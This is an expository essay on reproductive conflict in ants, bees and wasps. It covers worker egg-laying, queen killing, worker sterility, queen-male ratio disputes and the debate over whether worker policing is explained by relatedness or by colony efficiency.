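Many workers of *Bombus terrestris*, the buff-tailed bumblebee, lay eggs, but few of the adult males are their sons. Colonies live for one season and rear males towards the end of it. Biologists call this stage the competition phase because the queen and workers attack each other and destroy and eat eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen. Genetic studies found that 38 per cent of the workers laid eggs but that very few of those eggs became adult males. In three other colonies, 13 per cent of workers laid eggs, and the queen ate almost all of them. The fraction of workers that lay eggs in this species seems to be larger than the fraction that have sons in *B. wilmattae*. A small share of workers'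 sons among the males is therefore poor evidence that workers refrain from trying to reproduce.

In stingless bees, a large group of mostly tropical bees, the contest can take place over each cell of the comb. Workers fill a cell with food, the queen lays an egg on it, and the workers seal it. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, point out that many more workers crowd round the cell than the job requires, and that the queen often behaves aggressively towards them. A worker closes the cell with her abdomen inside it, a position from which she could also lay. In some species workers later reopen sealed cells and add an egg of their own. The male larva hatches quickly, then hunts down and kills the queen's daughter in the same cell. The share of males produced by workers ranges from none in some stingless bees to most in others. Strassmann and Queller think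 the egg-laying rituals differ so much between species because they evolved as moves and countermoves in a conflict, since a good method of cooperating would have had little reason to change.

Workers also reproduce in some wasps. *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) reports observations of undisturbed colonies in which workers commonly reproduced, even though both the queen and other workers policed them.

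Honey bees are close to the other extreme. Workers lay only about 0.1 per cent of the eggs in a colony with a queen, according to *Structure and function of gene regulatory networks associated with worker sterility*, and the queen produces nearly all the males. Workers also have much smaller ovaries than queens. *Genome-Wide Differential DNA Methylation in Reproductive, Morphological, and Visual System Differences* notes that 95 to 99 per cent of the structures that would become egg-producing tubes degenerate while a worker is still a larva.

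The remaining tubes work, however. The queen's pheromone normally helps to keep honey bee workers from reproducing. In *Notch signalling mediates reproductive constraint in the adult worker honeybee*, Duncan, Hyink and Dearden (2016) used a chemical to block Notch, a signalling pathway between cells. This promoted ovary activity in adult workers and overcame the pheromone's repressive effect. Workers also lay male eggs when the queen and brood are gone.

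### Killing the queen

Workers can also remove the queen, as if they wanted more room for their own or their sisters' sons. This usually works against them because only she can produce the next generation of workers and queens. In species whose colonies last one season, though, workers no longer need her once the colony has enough female brood and is rearing males.

Whether a worker then gains from the queen's death depends partly on how closely the workers are related to each other. If their average relatedness is *r*, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is *r*/2, and her relatedness to a son of the queen is always 0.25. Each time the colony rears a worker's son in place of a queen's son, she therefore gains

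*r*/2 − 0.25,

which is positive only if *r* is above 0.5. When the queen has mated once, *r* is 0.75 and the gain is 0.125. When two males have fathered equal numbers of workers, *r* is 0.5 and the gain disappears. If one of the two fathered 80 per cent of the workers, *r* is 0.59 and the gain is about 0.045. A worker who lays eggs herself gains more.

Loope tested this in the yellowjacket *Dolichovespula arenaria*, whose queens usually mate once or twice (*Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp*, 2015). Loope filmed laboratory colonies continuously to see when workers killed their queen (UC Riverside, *Study spells out why some insects kill their mothers*, 2015). Loope also collected wild colonies and inferred a killing when a mature colony had no queen. Workers were more closely related in colonies that had lost their queens this way than in colonies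 that had not. Both the number of fathers and the evenness of their shares contributed, as the formula predicts. If double mating simply made queens hardier, the evenness of the shares should not have mattered.

Some of the missing wild queens may have died of other causes, but there is no obvious reason why such deaths would correlate with relatedness among the workers. Strassmann and Queller report the same pattern across species, with queens disappearing more often in species where they mate once. Loope concludes that workers have interests of their own and are not "extrasomatic projections" of the queen's genome. The result counts against Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's claim that workers are not independent agents, since it would be very odd for a mere extension of the queen to kill her in just those colonies where the workers stand to gain.

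Queen killing also occurs in at least one ant whose colonies last for years, where the harm to the colony is easier to see. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, observed *Temnothorax* workers driving out or killing their only queen shortly after hibernation. Worker and brood numbers fell significantly. The surviving workers produced sons for several years, so they gained offspring while the colony shrank.

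### Ants and bees with sterile workers

Many ant workers cannot do any of this for their own sons, because they cannot have sons. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, compared whether ant workers are physically able to reproduce with whether they do so in a normal colony with a queen. In 42 per cent of the 546 species they classified, workers cannot produce offspring at all. In 47 per cent they can produce only males, and in 11 per cent they can produce both sexes. Yet in 95 per cent of the 522 species with data on reproduction, workers have no offspring while a queen is present. So in about half the species, workers can reproduce but do not while there is a queen, and observing their colonies would not distinguish them from permanently sterile workers.

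Peeters and Ito (2015), in *Wingless and dwarf workers underlie the ecological success of ants*, name the ants whose workers have no ovaries. Eight genera belong to the large subfamily Myrmicinae:

- *Cardiocondyla*
- *Carebara*
- *Monomorium*, which includes the pharaoh ant
- *Pheidole*, the big-headed ants
- *Solenopsis*, which includes the fire ants
- *Strumigenys*
- *Tetramorium*
- *Vollenhovia*

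The other six are *Anochetus*, *Brachyponera*, *Hypoponera*, *Leptanilla*, *Leptogenys* and *Myopias*, though biologists have confirmed the loss in only a few species of some of these genera.

Peeters and Ito also wrote that no bee or wasp workers are known to lack reproductive organs, though at least one stingless bee comes very close. *The nuclear and mitochondrial genomes of Frieseomelitta varia* (de Paula Freitas, Lourenço and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers are completely sterile in two stingless bee genera, *Frieseomelitta* and *Leurotrigona*.

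Sterility arises at different points in development, and in the pharaoh ant, *Monomorium pharaonis*, it begins before the egg hatches. Newly hatched larvae look alike whether they will become queens or workers, so Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Canalized gene expression during development mediates caste differentiation in ants*, predicted each larva's caste from its gene activity. They then stained the larvae for *vasa*, a gene that marks the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Only the larvae predicted to become reproductives had germline cells. Pharaoh ant workers therefore never have the cells needed to make eggs.

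*Frieseomelitta varia* workers develop ovaries, but all the ovary cells die while the worker is a pupa. Honey bee workers similarly lose most, but not all, of their egg-producing tubes.

Workers in a third group are not fully sterile. They keep their ovaries and some of their eggs can develop, but many cannot. *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* describes this in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. The protein made from *vasa* normally collects at one end of the developing egg, where it is needed to form the next generation's germline. In many worker-laid eggs it is in the wrong place, so fewer viable males develop, but the fat-filled eggs still feed the colony. Stingless bee workers also lay such food eggs, according to *Sequence and expression pattern of the germ line marker vasa*.

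Peeters and Ito link the loss of ovaries to small body size, an explanation that has little to do with selfishness. Most of the genera on their list contain workers with heads no more than a millimetre wide, and very small insects tend to have simpler organs. A colony can make more of these workers from the same food, and tiny workers can hunt prey and occupy spaces that larger ones cannot. They reject the alternative that workers became small because this secured the queen's monopoly on eggs. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since two other large subfamilies also have dwarf workers and none of those lack ovaries. But if the explanation is even partly right, some workers became sterile because ovaries used resources unnecessarily, not because selection was acting against selfish egg-laying.

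### Whether sterility can be reversed

An individual pharaoh ant worker probably cannot become fertile. Juvenile hormone regulates insect growth and helps to separate the castes, so experimenters gave a substance that mimics it to larvae that would have become workers. *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment* reports that the larvae grew into larger adults with a more queen-like form but no ovaries, possibly because they never had germline cells.

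Over evolutionary time, sterility seems much less permanent. Turner and colleagues placed 389 species on 400 possible evolutionary trees of the ants and estimated how often workers' reproductive abilities had changed. On average, complete sterility evolved 17 times and disappeared 20 times. It can disappear more often than it evolves because a lineage whose workers become sterile once may later split into several branches, in each of which workers regain fertility separately. Workers lost the ability to reproduce sexually about 16 times and regained it about 5 times.

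These numbers are uncertain because nobody has a complete family tree of ant species, only of genera, and Turner and colleagues had to infer some workers' abilities from related species. Even so, repeated reversals are biologically plausible. Every sterile worker has genes for making ovaries, because her sisters use the same genes when they become queens. To restore ovaries, a mutation would only have to stop the worker's development from switching off their growth.

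The estimate is a problem for Twyman and Gardner's result, which depends on sterility being permanent. A colony whose workers have no ovaries may behave like a fitness-maximizing agent for a very long time, but perhaps not forever.

Turner and colleagues also found that workers usually lost the ability to reproduce in steps. They first became worse at sexual reproduction, then could produce only males, and finally could produce no offspring. The earliest ant workers probably could reproduce fully but did not do so while the queen was present, though the evidence that they had this ability is much weaker than the evidence that they did not use it. Large colonies favoured the loss of workers' ability to mate, perhaps because each worker had little chance of replacing the queen. In one of their tests, the researchers found no such link between colony size and complete sterility.

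### The ratio of queens to males

A worker without ovaries can still affect which of her relatives the colony rears. Robert Trivers and Hope Hare showed in 1976 that workers and queens should disagree about this. Suppose that new queens and males take the same resources to rear and that the population produces *k* new queens for every male. Each male then fathers the offspring of *k* queens on average, so he has *k* times a queen's reproductive success.

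Weighted by relatedness, rearing a sister is worth 0.75 to a worker whose mother mated once, and rearing a brother is worth 0.25 × *k*. If the population produces equal numbers, *k* is 1 and a sister is worth three times as much as a brother, so workers that favour sisters spread more of their genes. As new queens become more common, each male gains more mates and brothers become more valuable. The two are worth the same when

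0.75 = 0.25 × *k*,

so *k* = 3. The workers' preferred ratio is three new queens to each male. If one sex costs more to rear, the same argument applies to the resources spent on each sex instead of the numbers.

The queen is related to both her sons and her daughters by 0.5, so they are worth the same to her when 0.5 = 0.5 × *k*, and she favours a ratio of 1:1. At the workers' preferred ratio, another son would be worth three times as much to her as another daughter. At any ratio between 1:1 and the workers' preference, workers gain from more sisters and the queen gains from more sons.

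None of these calculations includes a worker's own offspring. Taking away her ovaries therefore leaves the disagreement exactly as it was.

Strassmann and Queller report that Trivers and Hare found investment ratios closer to 3:1 than to 1:1 in ants whose colonies probably had a single queen that had mated once. Comparing colonies within one species is a better test, because workers' preferences should change with the number of fathers. Suppose some colonies have one father, others have two with equal shares, and the population produces 2.5 new queens per male overall. A brother is then worth 0.25 × 2.5, or 0.625, to any worker. A sister is worth 0.75 in colonies with one father, so workers there should rear only queens. In colonies with two fathers, a sister is worth only 0.5, so workers should rear only males.

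Sundström and colleagues found this split in the ant *Formica exsecta* in 1996. Colonies whose queens had mated once specialised in rearing new queens, while those whose queens had mated several times specialised in males. The difference arose because workers in the single-father colonies killed many of the male larvae. Both kinds of queen had laid the same proportions of male and female eggs. Killing the larvae wastes the resources the colony has already put into them, and Strassmann and Queller cite it as a case where conflict makes the colony less efficient.

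*Formica exsecta* workers have ovaries, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sterile workers. It does show that workers can pursue a divergent interest without laying eggs, through their care of the brood, which sterile workers also tend. How much a sterile worker can gain depends on her colony. Pharaoh ant colonies, for example, have many queens, which should make a worker more equally related to the females and males she rears.

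Workers also do not always act on their interests. According to Hammond and Keller, *F. exsecta* workers do not follow relatedness in determining who produces the males, though they apparently do when biasing the sex ratio.

### Which larvae become queens

Workers and queens usually develop from the same kind of fertilised egg, so there can also be conflict over which larvae become queens. A larva that becomes a queen has a chance of founding or inheriting a colony, while one that becomes a worker mostly helps others. In most species with distinct castes, workers determine the outcome by controlling food, because a larva needs much more of it to become a queen.

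*Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, lacks this control. Queens and workers develop in sealed cells of the same size with the same amount of food, so presumably nothing outside a larva prevents it from becoming a queen. Between 5 and 20 per cent of females become queens. Strassmann and Queller point out that this is far more than the colony can use, since it reproduces by dividing and needs a new queen only occasionally. Workers kill the surplus queens, which cannot do workers' jobs because they lack the leg baskets that workers use to carry pollen.

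Relatedness explains why so many larvae become queens despite the poor odds. Imagine that a colony rears 1,000 females and picks one of its spare young queens at random to head a new colony. A larva that becomes the eleventh candidate has a 1 in 11 chance. If it is chosen, it takes the place of a full sister, which raises its relatedness to the new colony's head from 0.75 to 1. The expected gain is 0.25 ÷ 11, or about 0.023. The loss is the work it would have done, perhaps a thousandth of the colony's output. Even with 100 candidates, the gain would be 0.0025, still more than the loss. Each larva does better by becoming a queen, and the colony loses up to a fifth of its workforce. *Inclusive fitness theory* (2001) reports that a full version of this kind of calculation gives predictions close to the overproduction that biologists observe in *Melipona*.

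Other stingless bees rear queens in larger cells, but some larvae in worker-sized cells become queens anyway. In some species a larva tunnels into the next cell and eats the food there. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a few larvae become queens on a worker's ration. Only 0.6 per cent of the females from worker-sized cells are these dwarf queens, but the cells are so numerous that they produce 86 per cent of the queens the colonies rear. Workers kill dwarf queens more readily than they kill normal ones, and dwarfs make up only 22 per cent of the queens that go on to reproduce. These percentages imply that a dwarf queen is roughly a twentieth as likely as a normal one to reproduce. For the larva, that is evidently still better than having no chance of heading a colony.

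Honey bee workers have better control over which larvae become queens, because they feed future queens special food in extra-large cells. They still rear several queens when a colony divides, perhaps as insurance. The first queen to emerge finds the others in their cells and stings them to death. By contrast, a leafcutter ant colony of the genus *Atta* may have millions of workers but only one queen, and it collapses when she dies. Strassmann and Queller suggest that such colonies keep no spare queen because competition between queens could harm both the current queen and her workers.

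Conflict over caste may continue even in species whose workers have no ovaries. In pharaoh ant colonies, larvae that would become queens or males are culled young while adult queens are present. The culling stops if experimenters remove the queens. *Transcriptomic basis and evolution of the ant nurse-larval social interactome* notes that nobody knows which members of the colony kill the larvae, so the queens could be suppressing rivals, the workers could be adjusting how many reproductives the colony rears, or both.

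### How selfless these insects are

The three senses of "selfless" often give different answers for the same insect.

| Insects | In behaviour | In disposition | In interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bombus wilmattae* workers | Most have no sons, but a few produce most of the males | Not the mothers; unknown for the rest | No |
| *Bombus terrestris* workers | Not during the competition phase | Not those that lay | No |
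| *Dolichovespula arenaria* and *Temnothorax* workers | Not when they kill the queen | Not those that kill her | No |
| Honey bee workers | Almost all, while the queen lives | Not those that lay once the queen and brood are gone | No |
| *Formica exsecta* workers | Not when they kill male larvae | Not those that kill them | No |
| *Melipona* larvae | Not those that become surplus queens | Not those that become surplus queens | No |
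| Workers that cannot produce offspring | They lay no viable eggs; other behaviour needs separate evidence | Untested, apart from egg-laying | Not over the sex ratio, where relatedness to males and females differs |

*Melipona* workers that kill surplus queens are harder to classify. The killing is a form of conflict, but it also spares the colony from feeding queens that do no work and might threaten the old queen. The workers' interests here largely coincide with the colony's, while the larvae's interests diverge from both.

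Permanently sterile workers come closest to selflessness, but mostly because they cannot reproduce. A pharaoh ant worker would not lay eggs even if nothing punished her for it, so she meets the definition of a selfless disposition with respect to egg-laying. But this is because she has no germline, so we cannot infer from it how she would treat her brothers or a larva developing into a queen. She could still act against the colony in those cases, so an experiment on her disposition would have to test them directly.

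## Worker policing and the dispute over why it exists

In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay male eggs, but few of those eggs become adults. In honey bees, tree wasps and buff-tailed bumblebees, the main reason is that other members of the colony eat them. Biologists disagree about why workers evolved to eat eggs that would usually have become their nephews.

### Eating eggs and attacking layers

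Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used an enzyme to estimate how many eggs honey bee workers lay. For its first day, an egg contains only its mother's forms of this enzyme. Visscher chose colonies in which the queen had a single, uncommon form and most of the workers also had a second form from their fathers, so a fresh egg with both forms had to be a worker's. In combs of male cells that Visscher checked every two hours, 8 of 413 eggs had certainly been laid by workers. In combs left for 16 hours overnight, 4 of 1,549 had.

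Visscher put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes to find out how quickly they disappeared. The removal rate implies that half were gone in about 27 minutes. Visscher then worked backwards from the samples to estimate that workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs, though the data fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays these eggs, which is three or four bees in a full-sized colony. Workers are the mothers of about 0.1 per cent of adult males, so roughly one worker-laid egg in a hundred survives.

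Policing ends when the egg hatches, because honey bee workers treat larvae from worker-laid and queen-laid eggs alike. It must also slow down before then, because if workers kept removing worker-laid eggs at the initial rate for all three days of the egg stage, practically none would hatch.

In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers and colleagues filmed the policing. A wasp on a routine inspection puts her head into a cell for about three seconds, but one eating an egg keeps it there for about 40 seconds. Half the worker-laid eggs were gone within 40 minutes and 91 per cent within 16 hours, while 96 per cent of the queen's eggs were unharmed. The queen and the workers each did about half of the killing. The removal rate fell quickly with an egg's age, from 58 per cent in the first two hours to 16 per cent in the next two and 4 per cent in the two after that.

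The wasps also attacked workers while they were laying. In 18 per cent of 299 attempts, another worker grabbed the layer and tried to sting her or push her off the cell, and most of these attacks stopped her. The queen stopped another 6 per cent. According to *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee* (Châline, 2004), honey bee workers can also recognise nestmates with active ovaries and may attack them.

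### How workers recognise the eggs

Workers seem to tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones mainly by chemicals on the egg's surface. The best evidence comes from the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*, whose eggs are coated with waxy compounds called hydrocarbons. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (Moore and Liebig, 2010) reports that a group of shorter hydrocarbons associated with fertility made up about 35 per cent of the coating on eggs from queens of large colonies but only about 3 per cent on workers' eggs. In an earlier experiment, biologists coated worker-laid eggs with a queen's hydrocarbons, and workers then destroyed fewer of them.

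Part of this recognition is learned. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, published in 2024, reports on groups of workers kept without a queen. Initially, no more than 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived a day with these workers. After nine weeks of regular exposure to worker-laid eggs, 77 per cent survived. Survival rose only to 24 per cent in groups exposed to queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent in groups exposed to no eggs.

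Bumblebees lay several eggs together in a wax cell, which can also carry the queen's mark. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing*, moved eggs between cells that queens and workers had built, then placed the cells in other colonies. Workers destroyed all 24 cells with worker-laid eggs and worker-made wax. They destroyed between 67 and 83 per cent of cells in which the eggs, the wax or both came from a queen. All these rates are high, probably because the handling and the foreign smell disturbed the bees. Workers destroyed only a third of cells that came from their own colony and still held their original eggs.

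If workers could easily make their eggs smell like a queen's, policing would fail, as it does with a few rare honey bee lineages. In the common wasp, mimicking the queen's scent on eggs may be hard because one hormone appears to control both fertility and the signals on eggs. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020) points out that a worker with more queen-like eggs might also smell fertile herself, which could alert her nestmates.

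### The relatedness threshold

A worker always gains most from her own sons. She may also gain from destroying other workers' eggs, depending on how many males her mother mated with.

If *n* males fathered equal shares of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*. Full sisters are related to each other's sons by 3/8 and half-sisters by 1/8, so a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

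(1/*n*) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/*n*) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

This equals her relatedness to a son of the queen, 1/4, when *n* is 2.

| Fathers | Own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son | Gain when a queen's son replaces another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A worker who eats another worker's egg to make room for one of the queen's gains genetically if the colony's workers have ten fathers, but loses if they all have the same father. In the colony with ten fathers, she would gain even more by laying an egg herself, but so would every other worker, and each of them gains by destroying the others' eggs.

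If the fathers' shares are unequal, *n* becomes the effective number of fathers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If a queen mates with three males who father 70, 20 and 10 per cent of her daughters, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 1.85, so relatedness would still not favour policing.

The queen gains from replacing her workers' sons with her own whether or not this threshold is met, because she is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by 0.25. In a small nest she can do much of the policing herself. A honey bee queen cannot watch up to 50,000 workers, but Ratnieks points out in his lecture slides *Male Production* that a larger colony also has more workers to police one another.

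### The 1989 experiment on honey bees

Several biologists derived the threshold in the 1980s, before anyone had shown that honey bee workers police. Honey bees were an obvious species to test because their queens mate with 10 to 20 males. It was also puzzling that so few males were workers' sons. Visscher had measured the proportion in an earlier study, using a recessive gene for pale body colour. Pale queens that had mated only with normally coloured males produced only pale sons, while half of their workers' sons were normally coloured. Visscher counted the normally coloured males, doubled the number, and found that about one male in a thousand was a worker's son.

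Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, then tested whether workers treat queen-laid and worker-laid male eggs differently. They used forceps to move queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen, and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, into neighbouring male cells of a comb. They put the comb into a third colony, in a part of the hive that its queen could not reach, and checked it at intervals.

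In an experiment with 15 colonies, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour, while queen-laid eggs remained. Every colony discriminated against the workers' eggs. The queen could not have removed them because a grid kept her away from the comb.

The experimental handling also harmed the queen's eggs. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014), workers in experiments of this kind killed about 98 per cent of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. Such a high error rate would make policing very wasteful in ordinary colonies, but when the same researchers watched queen-laid eggs left in place, workers removed only 9.6 per cent of those in male cells over two days. The queen replaced 85 per cent of the removed male eggs within three days.

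The experiment showed that honey bee workers police each other, as the relatedness explanation predicts. But another explanation predicts the same behaviour, so the experiment could not show that low relatedness among workers was the reason.

### Policing that improves the colony's output

Policing might also evolve because colonies produce less when workers lay eggs. Laying workers usually do little other work, and some spend time fighting over who gets to lay. The colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed. Workers may also replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs, so the colony raises fewer new workers or queens.

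These losses can make policing worthwhile even when workers are more closely related to nephews than to brothers. If the queen mated once, a worker loses 0.125 in relatedness each time a brother replaces a nephew. An additional brother is worth 0.25 to her, so she gains overall if each egg she removes also lets the colony rear, on average, more than half an additional brother.

Eating male eggs can bring a third benefit to workers who would gain from a higher proportion of new queens. The colony has used few resources on an egg, so killing males at this stage wastes much less than killing them as larvae.

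The relatedness and efficiency explanations are compatible, because Hamilton's rule includes both relatedness and the number of offspring gained or lost. The dispute is over which one explains the differences between species. If relatedness does, workers should have fewer sons in species whose queens mate with many males than in species whose queens mate once. If efficiency does, the number of workers' sons should depend on how much worker reproduction reduces the colony's productivity, and only a little on how many males the queen mates with.

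### Comparing species

Hammond and Keller tested these predictions with their data on 50 species. Related species tend to resemble each other, so four honey bee species with the same habits might be one piece of evidence counted four times. Hammond and Keller therefore compared evolutionary changes along the family tree instead of treating each species as independent. They found no significant link between workers' relatedness to queens' sons and workers' sons and the share of males that workers produced. If anything, the trend ran opposite to the prediction. They also found no link between that share and colony size.

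They concluded that the costs of worker reproduction probably explain most of the differences. They also suspected that policing seemed linked to multiple mating because biologists had looked for it mainly in species whose queens mate many times. Workers also police one another in the hornet *Vespa crabro*, even though its queens usually mate once, and the queen produces all the males.

However, the data were better suited to detecting a strong effect of relatedness than a moderate one, because workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons in only seven of the 50 species.

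Two years later, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks published a larger comparison in the *American Naturalist* and reached the opposite conclusion. It included parentage data for 90 species and behavioural data for 41. Ratnieks gives the main results:

| | Workers more closely related to the queen's sons | Workers not more closely related to the queen's sons |
|---|---|---|
| Species in which workers police | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
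| Average share of males that are workers' sons | 0.14% (15 species) | 14% (75 species) |

In the 75 species in the bottom row, workers are more closely related to other workers' sons. The differences remained significant after Wenseleers and Ratnieks controlled for the species' family tree.

The larger comparison is better evidence that relatedness matters, partly because it has about twice as many species in the group where relatedness favours policing. A hundredfold difference in workers' share of the males is hard to dismiss. But the same data support part of Hammond and Keller's argument. In about a fifth of the species where relatedness gives workers no reason to police, they do so anyway. Where relatedness favours workers' sons over the queen's, workers still produce only 14 per cent of the males on average, partly because the queen polices them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found queen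 policing in about nine tenths of the species where relatedness does not favour worker policing, and in none of the four species with data where it does.

Genetic data can also make policing look more common than it is. If every male in a colony is the queen's son, the workers may have destroyed one another's eggs, or they may never have laid any. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues raise this problem in *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) and object to how biologists have interpreted the exceptions. Biologists count policing as support for the relatedness explanation in species whose queens mate many times, but attribute it to efficiency in species whose queens mate once. Used this way, the relatedness explanation can be shown to be wrong only if policing is missing where queens mate many times.

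### Comparing colonies of the same species

Comparing colonies within a species avoids many of the differences between species, but the results are mixed. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers policed more in colonies whose queens had mated several times. They studied only nine colonies, and Olejarz and colleagues report that a later investigation did not find the pattern.

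The red honey ant of Australia is a possible counterexample. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant* (2020) reports that one colony's queen had an effective number of 3.5 mates, which makes workers related to each other's sons by about 0.20 on average. They should have preferred the queen's sons, to whom they are related by 0.25, but workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. Only two colonies had produced males, including this one, and the result has other possible explanations. Egg-laying workers may escape notice because the nest has many chambers with a few workers in each, or the queen may have been losing her fertility.

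Moore and Liebig tested the carpenter ant at different stages of colony growth. Its queens mate once, so relatedness does not favour policing. Colonies of more than 1,000 workers destroyed every worker-laid egg they were given, but in colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90 per cent survived. Relatedness cannot explain this difference, because it stays the same as the colony grows.

The result also fits poorly with the simplest form of the efficiency explanation, which would predict the strictest policing in small colonies, where losing a worker's labour does the most harm. Moore and Liebig suggest that laying is so harmful in a young colony that workers have nothing to gain from it, which would make policing unnecessary. Young queens' eggs also smell much like workers' eggs, so workers that police might eat the queen's eggs by mistake.

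Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* police even though they are clones of each other, which is the clearest evidence that policing can evolve without a genetic conflict. Châline takes this as a sign that uncontrolled reproduction does the colony great harm. A clone's genes spread equally well through any nestmate's offspring, so she gains from destroying an egg only if this makes the colony more productive.

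### How small costs can reverse the prediction

Olejarz and colleagues worked out how large an effect on colony output has to be before it matters. They modeled a gene variant that makes workers police, to see whether it would spread if it started out rare, and did not calculate relatedness.

At first, the variant reaches a colony in one of two ways. One of the queen's *n* mates may carry it, in which case 1/*n* of the workers inherit it and police. Or the queen may carry one copy, in which case half of them do. For these two kinds of colony, let

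- *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the queen's share of the males when 1/*n* and half of the workers police, and
- *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the colony's output of young queens and males, compared with 1 for a colony without police.

The variant spreads if

½(*q*₁ + *q*₂)*e*₁*e*₂ > 2 − *e*₂ − (1 − *q*₁)*e*₁.

If policing has no effect on output, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are both 1, and the condition reduces to *q*₂ > *q*₁. The queen's share of the males rises with the proportion of workers that police. With one mate, all workers police in the first kind of colony, so *q*₁ is larger and the variant cannot spread. With two mates, half the workers police in both kinds, so the variant is neutral. With three or more, *q*₂ is larger and the variant spreads. The relatedness calculation gives the same threshold.

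Small changes in output can overturn it. In a hypothetical colony, the queen produces 90 per cent of the males when a third of the workers police, 92 per cent when half do and 97 per cent when all do.

| Mates | Effect of policing on output | Left side | Right side | Does policing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.910 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5% lower | 0.901 | 0.906 | No |
| 1 | None | 0.945 | 0.970 | No |
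| 1 | 1% higher | 0.964 | 0.960 | Yes |

A change of 1 per cent or less matters this much because it affects everything the colony produces, including young queens, while the relatedness benefit comes only from the few males who would otherwise have had a different mother. Policing could persist despite a larger loss of output if it had a larger effect on parentage. For instance, if the queen's share of the males rose from 50 to 70 per cent as the proportion of workers that police rose from a third to half, policing in a colony whose queen had three mates could persist despite a loss of nearly 4 per cent.

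Ratnieks's 1988 model included colony output, but he thought policing was unlikely to reduce it. Olejarz and colleagues argue that policing could either raise or lower output. Police spend time searching for eggs and sometimes destroy the queen's. But they also recover food by eating eggs, and workers whose eggs never survive may evolve to work on other tasks instead. A moderate number of police might help the colony, while a larger number might waste effort.

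Few measurements exist to settle the question. In honey bees, workers mistakenly remove 9.6 per cent of the queen's male eggs, and she replaces 85 per cent of those within three days, so about 1.4 per cent are lost. Workers remove only 4.1 per cent of her eggs from worker cells, but she replaces just 61 per cent of those in the same time, so the loss is similar, at about 1.6 per cent. These losses are low, but they aren't obviously negligible in a model where half a per cent of total output can matter. However, honey bee queens mate so often that the resulting relatedness leaves more room for error in policing.

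The model weakens the claim that mating frequency alone predicts policing. Relatedness still matters in the model, because the number of mates affects whether the same small effect on output can determine if selection favors policing in a given species.

### Policing by competitors

Neither low relatedness nor efficiency seems to explain policing in the buff-tailed bumblebee. The queen mates once, and an earlier experiment found that worker reproduction did the colony little or no harm. Zanette and colleagues watched ten colonies during the competition phase at the end of the season, when workers laid 69 per cent of the eggs. Only about 7 per cent of the workers' eggs escaped being eaten, and the queen and workers ate roughly equal numbers.

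Many of the workers that ate eggs were themselves trying to reproduce. Zanette and colleagues dissected them and found that 17 of 22 egg-eaters had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 workers not seen eating eggs. The researchers call this selfish policing. A worker is more closely related to her own son than to a nestmate's, so she gains if eating the nestmate's egg makes room for her own. Tree wasp workers may police for the same reason, since five of those that attacked an egg-layer had just laid an egg themselves.

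Competition does not explain why the bumblebee workers ate few or none of the queen's eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is only 0.25, so a selfish worker should eat the queen's eggs first. Zanette and colleagues suggest that workers may avoid eggs with the mark of a productive queen. But the queens were laying fewer eggs than the workers, so the reason remains unclear.

These findings suggest that policing can begin as competition between workers and persist for other reasons. Bumblebees probably resemble the early social ancestors of honey bees, and high mating frequencies evolved later. If so, laying workers in those ancestral colonies may have eaten each other's eggs before changes in relatedness made it beneficial for non-laying workers to do the same.

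### Whether workers are only removing dead eggs

In 2004, Christian Pirk and colleagues proposed a much simpler explanation, that policing is hygiene. They found that worker-laid honey bee eggs hatched less often than queen-laid ones, and argued that workers were removing eggs that would never have developed. If this were right, egg-eating would not be a way of controlling reproduction, and there would be little conflict to explain.

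Madeleine Beekman and Benjamin Oldroyd replied in 2005 that honey bee workers must use cues other than viability. In their tests, queen-laid eggs hatched slightly less often than worker-laid ones. Two earlier studies, including Pirk's, had found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often, and Ratnieks and Visscher had found no difference. These findings conflict, perhaps because eggs are easily damaged when experimenters move them.

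Even where workers' eggs hatch less often than the queen's, the difference can be far too small to explain the lack of workers' sons among adult males. In the common wasp, 68 per cent of worker-laid eggs hatch, compared with 82 per cent of queen-laid eggs. If workers removed only the eggs that would have failed anyway, a worker-laid egg would still be more than four fifths as likely to hatch as a queen-laid one. Yet these colonies appear to have no adult males that are workers' sons.

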